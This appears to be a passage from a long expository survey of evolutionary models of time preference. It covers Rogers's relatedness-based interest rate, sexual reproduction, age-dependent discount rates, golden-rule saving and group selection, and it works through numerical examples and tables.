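Robson and Szentes criticize Rogers's 2 percent prediction but keep several parts of his theory. They agree that preferences can be derived from reproductive value, provided that reproductive value accounts for what each child receives. They also keep the form of his utility function, which adds a parent's expected reproductive value to her children's and discounts for population growth. They accept that relatedness affects the trade-off between a parent's consumption and a child's.

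Their example also has limits. It has only three ages, and they chose the pattern of food and births to create a strong motive for giving. It shows that relatedness and population growth do not fix the interest rate by themselves, but not how far the rate would be from 2.4 percent in a realistic human population. That would depend on how strongly food affects survival at each age, which neither side measured.

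The agreement with observed interest rates therefore gives Rogers's formula little support. His theory is compatible with a rate of about 2 percent, but the same biology is compatible with quite different rates. A theory that leaves out relatedness can also give a rate of a few percent. Rogers mentions Gordon Getty's conclusion that the interest rate should be 1/T, which is 3.5 percent for a generation of 28.9 years. Getty reasoned from how quickly new individuals enter the population, and Rogers thinks the similarity of the results is probably a coincidence.

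Rogers's calculation concerns a mother and her daughter, but early humans may have shared food more widely. Robson and Robalino report that hunter-gatherers share food well beyond their immediate relatives, especially meat from group hunts. If a band pools its meat and divides it almost equally, a mother who gives up a portion does not decide which child gets it, so a relatedness of one half is the wrong figure for her gift. Robson and Robalino's own model assumes pooled food and asexual parents, so it has no factor of one half and can't be used to work out what relatedness would add.

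### Parents with and without a partner

Rogers attributed most of the interest rate to sexual reproduction, since the term ln 2/T appears only because children are imperfect copies of their parents. Robson and colleagues tested this idea by comparing parents who reproduce sexually with otherwise similar parents who reproduce alone. They dropped same-age transfers, which had made the three-age example too awkward for this comparison, and let parents give food only to newborns.

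In the model, each adult divides her food between her newborns and herself. The food she gives improves the newborns' chances of surviving their first period, and the food she keeps improves her own chances of surviving to the next age. Nobody can store food. Gifts have no effect after the first period, so all children who reach age 1 are alike, which avoids most of the complications that would arise if some were richer than others.

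The parent's problem is a dynamic programme, a series of decisions that one can solve by starting with the last and working backwards. In a constant population, if a one-year-old has a value of 1, an adult's reproductive value is

surviving newborns + (her chance of surviving × her value at the next age)

At her last fertile age, a mother has no later fertile age to survive for, so she gives all her food to her newborns. This determines her value at that age, and therefore what her survival is worth one age earlier. At that earlier age, she divides her food so that the last bit does as much good whether she keeps it or gives it to her newborns. The same step can be repeated back to the start of adulthood. In a growing population, the values also have to be divided by the growth factor, which depends on her choices. Robson and colleagues show that exactly one growth factor is consistent with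 the best choices.

As an illustration, suppose a young adult has one unit of food and one newborn, while an old adult has two units and two newborns. Each unit of food raises a newborn's chance of survival by 0.625. The old adult gives each child one unit, so her reproductive value is 1.25. If the young adult keeps an amount s, she reaches old age with probability 0.598 times the fourth root of s. If reproduction is asexual, her best choice is to keep 0.2 units and give away 0.8. She then has 0.5 surviving newborns now and a 40 percent chance of reaching old age, when her reproductive value will be 1.25. Her total is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, so the population is constant.

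With sexual reproduction, a couple has twice as many children as one asexual parent would, and each parent contributes half of the food. A parent who gives an extra unit of food gives up all of it, but only half of the benefit reaches children with her rare gene. She therefore stops giving when an extra unit for newborns does twice as much good as an extra unit for herself. Robson and colleagues compare this to a free-rider problem in which the children are a public good and each parent contributes too little. Both parents would be better off with the allocation from the asexual case.

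At a given level of crowding, the sexual population grows more slowly because parents give too little, so it stops growing at a smaller size. Robson and colleagues assume that adults in this less crowded population survive better on the same food, while newborns do not. In the example, adult survival must rise by 14 percent to keep the population constant.

| | Without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|
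| Food a young adult gives to newborns | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Food she keeps | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Newborn's chance of surviving | 50% | 25% |
| Young adult's chance of reaching old age | 40% | 60% |
| Later food that makes up for one unit now | 2.5 | 1.67 |

Sexual parents invest less in their children, but they are more patient about their own food. Relatedness has no direct effect on the last row. The young adult's survival matters to selection only because she can have more children later, and those children will also be related to her by one half. When she compares food now with food in old age, the half applies to both and cancels. She discounts food in old age less because she is more likely to be alive then.

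Robson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about crowding, sexual parents always give less to newborns and survive better themselves. The effect on patience about food is less certain. In the example, each unit of food helps a newborn equally, however much it has already received. If the first few mouthfuls instead help most, extra food now is more valuable to a young mother who gives only 0.4 units, because her newborns are hungrier. This makes her less patient, and if returns diminish quickly enough, the effect can outweigh her better chance of survival. Robson and colleagues therefore claim only that sex may increase patience, and that Rogers's conclusion does not hold in general.

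Robson and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is not directly comparable with Rogers's. Rogers asked how much food a daughter would have to receive later to make up for food her mother gives up now, and relatedness matters for that. Robson and colleagues calculated how much food the mother herself would have to receive later to make up for food she loses now. A person could be patient about her own old age and still demand a high return before saving for her daughter. The two results conflict only if one takes Rogers's rate as a general measure of impatience, as he did when he equated it with the market interest rate.

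The size of the effect also depends on how parents behave towards each other. In most mammals, the father contributes nothing to raising the young. A mother on her own would give more than if she had a partner's help, but the factor of one half would still reduce her incentive. Robson and colleagues suggest that when both parents stay, they may get around the free-rider problem. Hormones that make couples fall in love could help, and so could a long relationship in which each parent does a fair share as long as the other does. Where this works, parents should divide their food more as asexual parents would, giving more to their newborns and keeping less for themselves.

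## Why the evolved rate should change with age

The examples in the last section had only two or three ages, so one rate was enough for each trade-off. Over a full life, the rate should vary with age, because a woman of forty has fewer births ahead of her than a woman of twenty, so staying alive adds less to her fitness.

### Fewer births ahead

Suppose that women have children at a steady rate from age 20 to age 45, that the population is constant, and that few women die between those ages. A woman has all of her births ahead of her at 20 and a fifth of them left at 40. Protecting her from a danger therefore adds five times as much to her type's growth at 20 as at 40, which amounts to an average discount rate of 8.0 percent a year. The rate rises as she ages, from 4.5 percent between 20 and 25 to 13.9 percent between 35 and 40, because the same five years use up a larger share of her remaining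 births.

According to Rogers, reproductive value falls after maturity because fewer years of life remain and because fertility declines. Economists had long recognised the first reason, but Rogers believed that nobody had considered the second before. Most of his age effects depend on the decline in fertility.

### A woman of twenty in nineteenth-century Utah

In the example, the woman herself has to receive the benefit. Rogers's longer model lets it go to a child or grandchild if it is worth more to them. He combined birth and paternity records from Mormons in nineteenth-century Utah with a standard life table in which women live 47.5 years on average, then rescaled the births to keep the population constant. The number of children a woman has at each age is random in this model, and each benefit goes entirely to one person.

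The table compares Rogers's results for a 20-year-old woman with the simple example. Based on his rates, the last column shows what a benefit at the end of each interval is worth to her at age 20.

| Age interval | Rate if only she can benefit (example) | Rogers's rate | Value at 20 of one unit at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 4.5% | 5.9% | 0.74 |
| 25–30 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 0.58 |
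| 30–35 | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.55 |
| 35–40 | 13.9% | 0.7% | 0.53 |

Rogers's four rates average 3.2 percent. He gives the discount factor for the whole twenty years as 0.529, presumably calculated from unrounded rates. The rate for a five-year delay is 5.9 percent, nearly twice that average.

The predicted discount rate falls after 30 because a woman's children are growing up. By 40, her reproductive value may be a fifth of what it was at 20, but a daughter she had at 20 now has the reproductive value she had at that age. Halved for relatedness, a benefit given to the daughter is worth 0.5 to the mother, compared with 0.2 if she keeps it. She therefore gives it to the daughter, and the discount factor from 20 to 40 is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The same thing happens later with grandchildren. The rate rises and falls about once a generation and settles near 2 percent.

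For delays of five to ten years, Rogers expects young adults to discount fastest, older adults less, and children under about thirteen least. In a constant population, the rise in a child's reproductive value between eight and twelve exactly offsets the chance that she dies in between, so delaying a benefit within childhood barely reduces its value.

All of these rates apply to benefits that improve survival, and Rogers did not attempt to convert them into rates for food.

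### Why mortality matters so little

Rogers repeated the calculation with female life expectancies of 20 and 80 years, and the rates hardly changed. This is surprising given the earlier result that the discount rate for births in a constant population equals the adult death rate.

The difference comes partly from what is being traded. Suppose that 3 percent of the women in the simple example die each year. If a woman trades a birth at 20 for births at 40, those deaths add the full 3 percentage points to her rate. If she trades protection at 20 for protection at 40, her rate rises only from 8.0 to 9.7 percent. This increase is smaller because mortality also makes protection at 20 less valuable, since a woman saved at 20 may die at 30 before having the rest of her children.

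Rogers's explanation is that a constant population with high mortality must also have high fertility, which makes a delayed benefit worth more. This can't be the reason when the woman keeps the benefit for herself, because a proportional rise in births makes survival more valuable at both ages. High fertility could still make a delayed benefit worth more if it goes to her children, because the more she has, the more likely one of them will be alive to receive it.

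The fertility records affect the result more than the death rates do, mainly by changing the age at which the rate peaks. The rate peaks in the late teens or early twenties with data from Utah and Libya, and in the late twenties with data from Taiwan. Rogers found suitable records for men from only three populations, and the age of the peak varies more for men.

### Rates that fall with delay but cause no reversals

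In Rogers's results, the rate for a given stretch of life is nearly the same whatever the age at which the person decides, so the drop in the 20-year-old's rate from 5.9 to 0.7 percent as the delay gets longer need not indicate present bias. Robert Strotz and George Ainslie had argued that any departure from a constant rate must produce preference reversals, but Rogers points out that they assumed the rate depends on delay and not on age.

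For example, a woman might choose between a benefit at 30 and one that is 20 percent larger at 35. Rogers's rate for those five years is 1.2 percent a year, so she will wait for anything more than 6 percent larger. At 20 she chooses the later benefit, and at 30 she still prefers it. If the rate depended on delay instead, then at 30 she would discount the five years at 5.9 percent a year, because they would be immediately ahead of her. She would then need 34 percent more to wait, so she would switch to the earlier benefit.

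Rogers's curves for different ages at decision coincide only approximately, so a reversal is still possible between two offers that are almost equally good.

### Ageing and unknown dangers

Rogers took birth and death rates as given. In 2003, Peter Sozou and Robert Seymour published a model in which selection also shapes those rates. Lu and Wang restate its equations in *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan*. In the model, an animal divides its effort between reproducing now and maintaining its body, while an external hazard such as predation kills some animals whatever they do. If few animals reach old age, there is little benefit in maintaining a body that would still be healthy then, so selection favours early reproduction even though the body then declines later. Ageing is therefore partly a result of discounting the future.

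Falling fertility causes discounting, as does the risk of death. In the model, the discount rate at any age is the death rate minus the proportional growth rate of fertility. If an animal has a 2 percent annual risk of death and its fertility is falling by 5 percent a year, it should discount future chances to reproduce at 7 percent a year. In later life, mortality rises and fertility falls faster, so the discount rate goes up.

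In early adulthood, an animal's estimate of its risk of death can fall with age if it does not know how dangerous its surroundings are. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, had already studied risks of unknown size. Suppose predators kill 2 percent of adults a year in a safe place and 10 percent in a dangerous one, and the animal is equally likely to live in either. It should start with an estimate of 6 percent. Each year it survives makes the safe place more likely, so the estimate falls. The next table adds a death rate from ageing, using parameter values from one of Lu and Wang's simulations.

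| Years since becoming adult | Estimated risk from predators | Risk from ageing | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 60 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The rate falls while the animal is learning the risk from predators and rises once the effect of ageing outweighs that of learning. If fertility also declined, the rise would start earlier and be steeper. If the animal knew the risk from the start, the rate would not fall early in life.

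### Growing bodies

A growing animal has another reason to want food early. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2008) models animals that divide their energy among births, bodily repair and growth. A larger body gathers more energy. In the paper's main case, the best plan is to grow without reproducing until maturity, then reproduce without growing. Mammals, birds and most insects roughly follow this plan, though humans keep growing for a few years after they become fertile.

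For an adult, the discount rate has three parts:

death rate + growth rate of the energy cost of a birth + population growth rate

The second part corresponds to the falling fertility in Sozou and Seymour's model. As a woman ages, conception takes longer and more pregnancies fail, so each child takes more energy. Just after maturity, this part may be negative, because conception is still getting easier.

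Between two ages in childhood, neither the death rate nor population growth enters the formula directly. A girl who dies before maturity leaves no children whether she got an extra meal at five or at eight, and getting it at five does not by itself make her give birth sooner. The earlier meal helps because it lets her grow sooner, and the extra tissue helps her get more food, which she can also use to grow. If each unit of food spent on growth brings in another 0.1 units a year, one unit at age five becomes 1.35 by age eight, and her discount rate is 10 percent. As she nears full size, extra growth takes more food and brings in less, so the rate falls.

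The combined curve is U-shaped. It is high at birth, falls until maturity or a little later, and then rises. Chu and colleagues derive this shape from assumptions about costs that they consider plausible but did not measure. For the curve to take this shape, the return on growth has to diminish, and the death rate and the cost of births eventually have to rise fast enough after maturity.

Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, reach the same conclusion about the young. They show that an individual who waits for a resource loses what it would have produced in the meantime, even if the resource is certain to arrive. In a version of their model with a constant death rate, growth stops when one more unit of body size adds an annual amount of food equal to the death rate. The discount rate therefore falls during growth until it equals the death rate, then stays constant. Because this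 version has no ageing, the discount rate does not rise again in old age as it does in the U-shaped pattern.

Chu and colleagues also found a case in which population growth makes individuals more patient. Extra food at ten makes a girl larger for life, so it increases her births throughout her fertile period, which might be centred on age 30. Extra food at 18 increases her births at 18. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the births from the earlier meal come twelve years later on average and so count for 11 percent less. This reduces the advantage of eating at ten over waiting until 18.

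### Feeding the young

Suppose that one unit of food at age ten helps a girl's genetic type spread as much as three units at thirty, which implies a discount rate of about 5.5 percent a year. She would gain by borrowing food from adults, but selection would not favour repaying them, since a borrower who kept the food would leave more descendants. Storing fat doesn't help, because it only moves food to later ages.

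Gifts within a lineage can shift food from adulthood to childhood, which loans can't do. If adults always feed the young, every member receives food as a child, and those who survive give food up as adults. In 1958 Paul Samuelson worked out the return on an arrangement in which each generation supports another. His example had the young supporting the old, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose that 80 out of every 100 ten-year-olds live to thirty and that the population is constant. If each thirty-year-old gives one unit of food to the ten-year-olds, each child gets 0.8 units. A group of 100 children receives 80 units, and the 80 who survive to thirty give back 80 units, so the group's return is zero.

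If the population grows by 1 percent a year, there are 22 percent more ten-year-olds for the same number of adults, so each child gets about 0.655 units. The 100 children receive 65.5 units and later give up 80, which is 22 percent more over twenty years, or 1 percent a year. No one has invested the food, and the return equals population growth because each generation of children is larger than the one that feeds it.

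In the constant population, a girl who survives gives up 1.25 units of food at thirty for each unit she received at ten, because she also makes up for those who died. But a unit at ten was worth three at thirty to her, so a variant that feeds its young more will outgrow the others. As gifts increase, each extra meal helps the children less, because they can use only so much food at once. If nothing else interfered, giving would increase until a unit at ten was worth 1.25 at thirty. The discount rate would then be 1.1 percent, all of it due to mortality. For the group as a whole, the rate would be zero, the same as its growth rate. Chu and colleagues describe this effect as transfers pushing the discount rate towards the rate of population growth.

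They expect the U to become flatter but not disappear once the model allows for fathers who are unsure which children are theirs, group members who leave the feeding to others, and parents whose death may waste everything already given to a child. Their model also has only one sex. With two, the factor of one half from Hamilton's rule would make parents stop giving sooner.

### Where the predictions part

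Rogers predicts that children will be patient, while Chu and colleagues predict that they will be impatient. The predictions differ because the benefit in Rogers's model is protection from danger, which a child cannot use to grow. For choices about food, Chu and colleagues' prediction seems better founded, at least before parents' gifts reduce the child's need.

The models also differ on early adulthood. Rogers puts the highest rates there, because a young woman's own reproductive value is falling and her children are still too young to take her place. Chu and colleagues put the lowest rates at about the same age, because growth has stopped and the costs of ageing are still small. Kageyama (2011), in *The intertemporal allocation of consumption, time preference, and life-history strategies*, also includes transfers between generations and finds the lowest rate in early adulthood. In Sozou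 and Seymour's model, young adults' rate depends on how much they know about local dangers.

Lu and Wang extend Sozou and Seymour's model to childhood and add parental care, which peaks later than fertility. They report that the rate is U-shaped in most of their simulations, with an average turning point between 35 and 40 that comes later when parental care peaks later. But their formula seems to give a rate that rises throughout life. In one of their curves, fertility grows by 10 percent a year at age 20, is steady at 30 and falls by 8 percent a year at 50, so its contribution to the rate goes from −10 percent to zero to +8 percent. Parental care has the same kind of effect, and mortality also increases with age. Adding up the yearly rates from birth does give a U, and Lu and Wang seem to have plotted this running total.

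In old age, the evolved rate depends on who can receive the benefit. A woman of fifty will have no more births. If a benefit can help only her own reproduction, as in Sozou and Seymour's model, waiting soon makes it worthless. If she can pass it on to her children, as in Rogers's model, her rate is closer to 2 percent. Robson and colleagues, whose model includes gifts to the young, also find that older individuals may be "too patient" and younger ones "too impatient".

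## Saving across generations and the golden rule

A mother who saves for her daughter makes a single transfer, but a farm or a herd can stay in a family for centuries, and each generation decides whether to build it up or run it down. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) concluded that natural selection would lead people to follow the golden rule for such saving, which is the saving rate that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption.

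### How much capital a family should keep

Let k be a family's capital per member, such as tools, livestock and cleared fields. If the family keeps k constant from year to year, each member can consume

c = k^α − (n + δ)k

The first term is output per member. With α = 1/3, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 percent, because a second plough helps less than the first. The second term is upkeep. Capital wears out at the rate δ and the family grows at the rate n, so each year the family has to replace worn-out capital and equip its new members.

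An extra unit of capital adds αk^(α−1) to output and n + δ to upkeep. Consumption is highest where these are equal:

αk^(α−1) = n + δ

If n + δ is 0.05, the best k is (0.333/0.05)^1.5, or 17.2. Each member then produces 2.58 units, puts a third of that into upkeep and consumes 1.72.

A less patient family might add capital only if it earned at least 5 percentage points more than its upkeep. It would stop at 6.1 units per member, where an extra unit yields 10 percent. Although it would save only a sixth of its output, it would consume 1.52 per head, 12 percent less than the golden-rule family.

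| Capital per head | Output | Upkeep | Consumption | Yield of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 1.83 | 0.30 | 1.52 | 10.0% |
| 10.0 | 2.15 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 7.2% |
| 17.2 | 2.58 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 5.0% |
| 30.0 | 3.11 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 3.5% |

A family can also save too much. The family in the last row could immediately consume 12.8 units of its capital per head and still have more to consume every year afterwards.

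At the golden rule, the return on capital after depreciation, αk^(α−1) − δ, equals the population growth rate n, so savings earn interest at that rate. In a constant population they earn nothing at the margin, because the last unit of capital produces only enough to offset its own depreciation.

### Selection in a crowded population

In Hansson and Stuart's model, families that consume more leave more descendants, but the environment can support only so many people. Adding land to the formula shows how these conditions favour the golden rule.

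Suppose output per head depends on land in the same way as on capital, so it is k^(1/3) times the cube root of land per head. Everyone starts with one unit of land. Families just replace themselves when each member consumes 1.52, and capital wears out at 5 percent a year. A population made up entirely of the impatient families above then stays constant.

A new golden-rule family could consume 1.72 units per head if it stayed the same size, but better-fed parents raise more children. If each extra 0.1 units of consumption adds half a percentage point to the family's annual growth, the family grows by about 0.56 percent a year and doubles every 125 years. Its members consume 1.63 units each, because the rest of the gain goes into capital for the new members. Since the family must supply this capital as well as maintain what it has, the best k is 14.7 instead of 17.2.

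As the thrifty family multiplies, everyone has less land. The impatient families soon consume less than 1.52 per head, the amount a family needs to replace itself, and begin to die out. Growth stops when the population is 28 percent larger than it was at the start. Golden-rule families then consume 1.52 per head, while any remaining impatient families consume 1.34.

This is also the largest population that the land can support. With so little land per head, no other saving rate would provide as much as 1.52, so a larger population would shrink however much its members saved. Patience leaves no one better fed in the end, because the extra output supports more people.

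This process differs from the one in Blume and Easley's investment models, where patient investors end up with nearly all the wealth regardless of how many children they have (cited in Levine, Modica and colleagues, *Evolution of Impatience*, 2015).

### The cost of building up capital

The comparison so far is between families that already have their preferred amount of capital. A family that starts with 6.1 units per head and wants 17.2 has to consume less for a while, and it should have fewer children than its impatient neighbours while it saves.

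Suppose the family begins to save a third of its output while land is still plentiful. Consumption drops at once from 1.52 to 1.22. It then recovers as capital accumulates, and passes 1.52 after about 25 years. By then each member has given up about 3.1 units in total, or two years' worth of the old consumption. The later gains make up for this after about 61 years. (These figures ignore small changes in the family's growth rate along the way.)

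If births rise and fall in proportion to consumption, the family is smaller for about 61 years than it would otherwise have been, and larger from then on. The advantage recurs every year. Fitness here is a long-run growth rate, so a one-time loss doesn't affect it, however large, as long as the family survives.

The family might starve if it cut its consumption too far, but it could avoid this by saving more slowly. It also needs its capital to last. If war or flood destroyed everything every forty years, the savers would keep giving up consumption without ever making up for it, and the impatient families would leave more descendants.

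### What "undiscounted" means

Hansson and Stuart say that the evolved agents act as if they maximised the undiscounted sum of the "per-capita felicities" of current and future generations. Felicity is the satisfaction one person gets from consumption at one time. "Per-capita" means that the agents count each generation's average once, however large the generation is.

If the population is constant, one unit of food for a descendant in the year 3000 matters as much as one unit for someone alive today. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, it is 1.82 times as large after sixty years. Each generation still has the same total weight, so each person born then has 0.55 of the weight of a person today. For food given to one individual, this is a discount rate of 1 percent a year. Collins (2013) can therefore describe the same result in *Natural selection and saving* as a discount rate equal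 to long-run population growth. Robson and Samuelson interpret it the same way, using the growth rate of the population that people compete with.

A woman's plough goes to her children when she dies, so mortality does not enter this rule, although it was half of the formula for an individual's own births. Rogers's formula for a gift to a daughter would give the same rule if children were exact copies of their parents.

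Total satisfaction over endless generations is usually infinite, but we can still rank two saving plans by keeping a running total for each and checking whether one eventually overtakes the other permanently. If satisfaction rises in proportion to consumption, the golden-rule family's total overtakes the impatient family's after 61 years and stays ahead.

Collins reports that Hansson and Stuart used population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few percent a year. The upper end of that range assumes tastes evolve fast enough to keep up with recent growth. Collins points out that people should then have become less patient as population growth sped up. If tastes evolved much earlier, the relevant growth rate is close to zero, and so is the predicted discount rate.

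Actual saving doesn't fit this prediction well. In the example, a golden-rule family saves a third of its output. Collins reports that saving in developed Western countries is well below the golden-rule level. Saving in Asian countries is closer to that level, and some people argue that it is above it. Collins suggests that risks shared by a whole population might explain the shortfall. The model may also be wrong about what selection favours.

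Hansson and Stuart also predicted differences between societies. They argued that a harsh environment makes extra consumption more valuable and keeps the population sparse, with more capital per person. Selection there should favour a taste for work and saving, which might explain why regions with harsh winters were the first to escape Malthusian poverty. Collins objects that some of these regions later became densely populated. The explanation could still work if tastes formed when the first settlers arrived and have hardly changed since, but this extra assumption fits awkwardly with the rapid evolution that the higher estimates of the discount rate rely on.

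### Children who are not copies

In the golden-rule argument, a family's savings go to people with the same inherited patience. Rogers lists sexual reproduction as one difference between his model and Hansson and Stuart's. Sozou (2009) notes in *Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* that models of this type ignore any conflict of interest between giver and receiver, which amounts to treating the two as genetically identical.

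In a constant population at the golden rule, an extra unit of savings is still one unit a generation later. With two parents, only half of it reaches children who carry a rare gene for saving, so a gene that made its carriers save a little less would spread. By Rogers's figure, saving would fall until capital earned 2.4 percent a year after depreciation. In the example, capital per head would be 9.6 instead of 17.2, and consumption 1.64 instead of 1.72. If crowding then brought everyone down to replacement level, the land would support about 9 percent fewer people than under the golden rule.

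The 2.4 percent figure is uncertain, but the halving of relatedness with each generation is enough to show that selection among sexually reproducing individuals needn't lead to the golden rule. Everyone in a growing population would still eventually consume more under that rule.

The golden rule may describe thrift that children learn at home better than thrift they inherit genetically, provided that they really do learn it from their parents. If nine out of ten children of a thrifty household become thrifty themselves, savings need to grow by only 11 percent per generation to keep the habit from declining. With a generation of 28.9 years, that is about 0.4 percent a year.

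### Wealth that does not become children

The golden-rule family spreads only because its extra consumption produces extra descendants. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, considers this one of the model's most important assumptions. He finds it reasonable over the very long run, since consumption can improve health or attract mates by showing that a person has resources to spare.

Robert Barro and Gary Becker built a well-known model in which parents value both consumption and children, and must trade one against the other. The biologist Alan Grafen asked what evolutionary purpose the consumption serves. If it doesn't help people reproduce, selection should remove the taste for it. Collins replies that people in developed countries consume much more than is biologically useful, so the model may describe their behaviour even if it can't explain how that behaviour evolved.

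This reply creates a problem for the golden rule. If people spend extra income on things that do not increase their number of children, a family with 1.72 units per head grows no faster than one with 1.52. If wealth leads people to have fewer children, selection favours the impatient family. Hansson and Stuart's argument therefore applies best to populations in which food limits births and survival, and those may be the only populations that an account of evolved tastes needs to consider. The argument gives little reason to expect that selection still favours golden-rule saving in rich countries.

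### Savings that others can take

Collins also objects that Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume savers can protect their property and pass it on. Theft can be treated as a kind of wear. If thieves take 5 percent of a family's capital every year, the family has to replace 10 percent of its capital each year instead of 5. The golden-rule family, with 17.2 units of capital per head, could maintain that amount only by cutting its consumption to 0.86. A family with 6.1 units would consume 1.22, which is now the maximum, although holding so little capital looked like the result of impatience when theft was ignored.

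In this case, a patient family that knows about the thieves can still choose the right amount of capital. Levine and colleagues modeled a situation in which patience itself is the problem. Farmers and "sheriffs" each start with a bushel of wheat. Farmers invest some of theirs and harvest a crop later. A sheriff who meets a farmer can invest in the means to punish and then demand payment. The punishment would come after the harvest, so an impatient farmer has little reason to fear it. The sheriff can see how patient a farmer is and demands less from an impatient one.

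Suppose an impatient farmer values wheat half as much for each period of delay. With one choice of numbers that fits the model, a patient farmer who meets no sheriff ends up with 1.47 bushels, and an impatient one, who invests less, ends up with 1.44. A sheriff can extract 1.08 bushels from the patient farmer but only 0.43 from the impatient one. Meeting a sheriff also brings both farmers the same amount of extra wheat, which doesn't affect the comparison. If farmers meet a sheriff more than about 5 percent of the time, the impatient ones do better on average.

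Fitness in this model is total wheat, with no discounting, so impatience has no built-in advantage. But Levine and colleagues prove that, for suitable parameter values, a stable population includes some impatient farmers, while the sheriffs evolve towards complete patience. Impatience would offer no protection if the sheriffs couldn't tell which farmers were patient, or guess it from how the farmers' parents had behaved. The model also has no inheritance of capital, so it can't be used to work out how much a family under threat should leave to its children.

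### Private savings and public works

Two-parent families save less than the golden rule requires, so the population is smaller. If neighbouring groups compete for land, a group that saved more could support more people and might replace the others. Selection between groups would then favour more patience than selection between individuals does.

Robson and Szentes (2014), in *A biological theory of social discounting*, apply this idea to two kinds of capital that each generation passes to the next. Individuals accumulate private capital by saving, and the group decides together how much public capital to accumulate. They assume private saving evolves through selection between individuals and public saving through selection between groups. At equilibrium, private capital earns at least 2 to 3 percentage points more than public capital.

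With a gap of 2.5 points, a benefit a century away would count about twelve times as much in a collective decision as in a private one. The halving of relatedness could by itself produce most or all of such a gap. For generations of 25 to 30 years, it adds 2.3 to 2.8 points a year to the return required on private savings, while the return on public savings may only have to match population growth.

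It matters that the group makes the public decision together, because a woman who privately saves more than her neighbours makes the sacrifice alone and may leave fewer descendants than they do. If she persuades the whole village to spend a month building a dam, everyone gives up that month, so her patience doesn't put her at a disadvantage to her neighbours.

We can put this into a simple condition for group selection. Let F be the share of the inherited differences in thrift that lies between groups, with the rest lying between members of the same group. Suppose that thrifty people leave fewer descendants than their neighbours by an amount L per generation, and that a group made up entirely of thrifty people outgrows one with none by G. Thrift spreads if

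F × G > (1 − F) × L

If a tenth of the differences lie between groups, G has to be more than nine times L. This is a demanding condition for private saving. For public works that everyone must help with, L is close to zero, so even small differences between groups may be enough.

Group selection still needs groups that differ in how much they save publicly. New groups must resemble the ones they came from, and groups with more public capital must grow faster or survive longer. Migration works against group selection by making groups more alike. Biologists have long disagreed about how often these conditions hold. Robson and Szentes present the division between the two kinds of selection as a hypothesis, so their gap of 2 to 3 points is what would follow if that hypothesis were true.

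Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether a public project is worth its cost. Howard (2013) notes in *Discounting for Personal and Social Payments* that they often discount the project's benefits at the market return on private investment. He argues that this return reflects how people trade off their own consumption now and later, whereas a public project benefits society in general. He designed laboratory experiments to test whether people discount the two kinds of benefit at different rates, and his subtitle, "Patience for Others, Impatience for Ourselves," indicates that they discount benefits to others less. This matches Robson and Szentes's prediction, but the cause could be simpler, since the chooser loses nothing when other people have to wait for money.

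### Neighbours who stay kin

Sozou reached a similar conclusion through relatedness. He studied a "viscous" population, in which many individuals stay near where they were born, so an animal's neighbours tend to be its relatives. A benefit to the neighbourhood in the distant future can then help the animal's genes even if the animal has died by then.

His population lives in patches that each hold the same number of individuals. Individuals reproduce by copying themselves. Most newborns replace someone in their own patch, and the rest move to a randomly chosen patch and replace someone there. From time to time, a copy of one whole patch replaces another. The total population never grows.

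An animal loses a future benefit to itself if it dies or if something destroys its patch. If μ is the individual death rate and ω is the rate at which patches are destroyed, its individual discount rate is

ω + μ

A benefit to the patch doesn't disappear when the animal dies, but it gradually goes to less closely related individuals. While the animal is alive, its own offspring replace the relatives that it loses to immigration. After its death, each neighbour that dies has a chance d of being replaced by an unrelated immigrant, where d is the share of newborns that move away. Relatedness therefore declines at the rate μd, and the social discount rate is

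ω + μd

The following table assumes that 3 percent of individuals die each year and that a patch has a 0.2 percent chance of being destroyed each year, so the individual rate is always 3.2 percent.

| Share of newborns that leave | Social discount rate | Value now of one unit to the patch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 3.2% | 0.20 |

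The two rates are equal only if every newborn leaves. The number of individuals in a patch has no direct effect on either rate. But Sozou thinks larger patches might lose fewer newborns and last longer, which would lower the social rate.

A low social discount rate does not make an animal generous. In a patch of fifty, an animal should give up one birth of its own only if the patch gains more than fifty births, one of which will be its own on average. Extra offspring that stay in the patch displace other relatives, which cancels the benefit of helping kin. Helping the patch to spread is worth much more. If a tenth of newborns leave, one takeover of another patch is worth ten births to the animal. A takeover a hundred years away is still worth about six births now, because its value falls by only 0.5 percent a year.

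Sozou then supposes that everyone has to contribute, as when a community forbids its members to dump waste. If each member of the patch gives up one birth, the animal gains as long as each contribution adds more than one birth to the patch, instead of more than fifty. Compulsion therefore makes the animals invest more in their patch. It does not change the social discount rate, because it multiplies the value of present and future benefits to the patch by the same factor.

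Sozou's gap between the individual and social rates is μ(1 − d), which is 2.7 percentage points if a tenth of newborns leave and 1.5 if half do. These figures are close to Robson and Szentes's 2 to 3 points, but they depend on the 3 percent death rate I chose for the example. The two gaps also measure different things, since Sozou's individual rate applies to an animal's own future births, while Robson and Szentes's private return applies to savings for the next generation. The models' agreement on the direction of the gap is more convincing because they derive it in different ways.

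Sozou's results still hold with two sexes, as long as males and females have the same birth and death rates and each patch always has equal numbers of both. He is more cautious about applying them to people, because the model's individuals don't age and its patches are all alike and never change size. The model also assumes that migrants go to a random patch, but people often move to the next village, where some of their relatives already live, so relatedness may fall more slowly at long delays than the formula implies.

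The benefits must also go to the local community more than to outsiders. This makes it harder to explain why people care about problems like climate change, which affect everyone. Planets do not compete with one another, so selection can't directly favour any particular discount rate for the welfare of the whole world. Sozou suggests that people care about the world's future anyway because concern for the long term evolved when almost everything people did affected only their own neighbourhood.

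## Risks that strike a whole population at once

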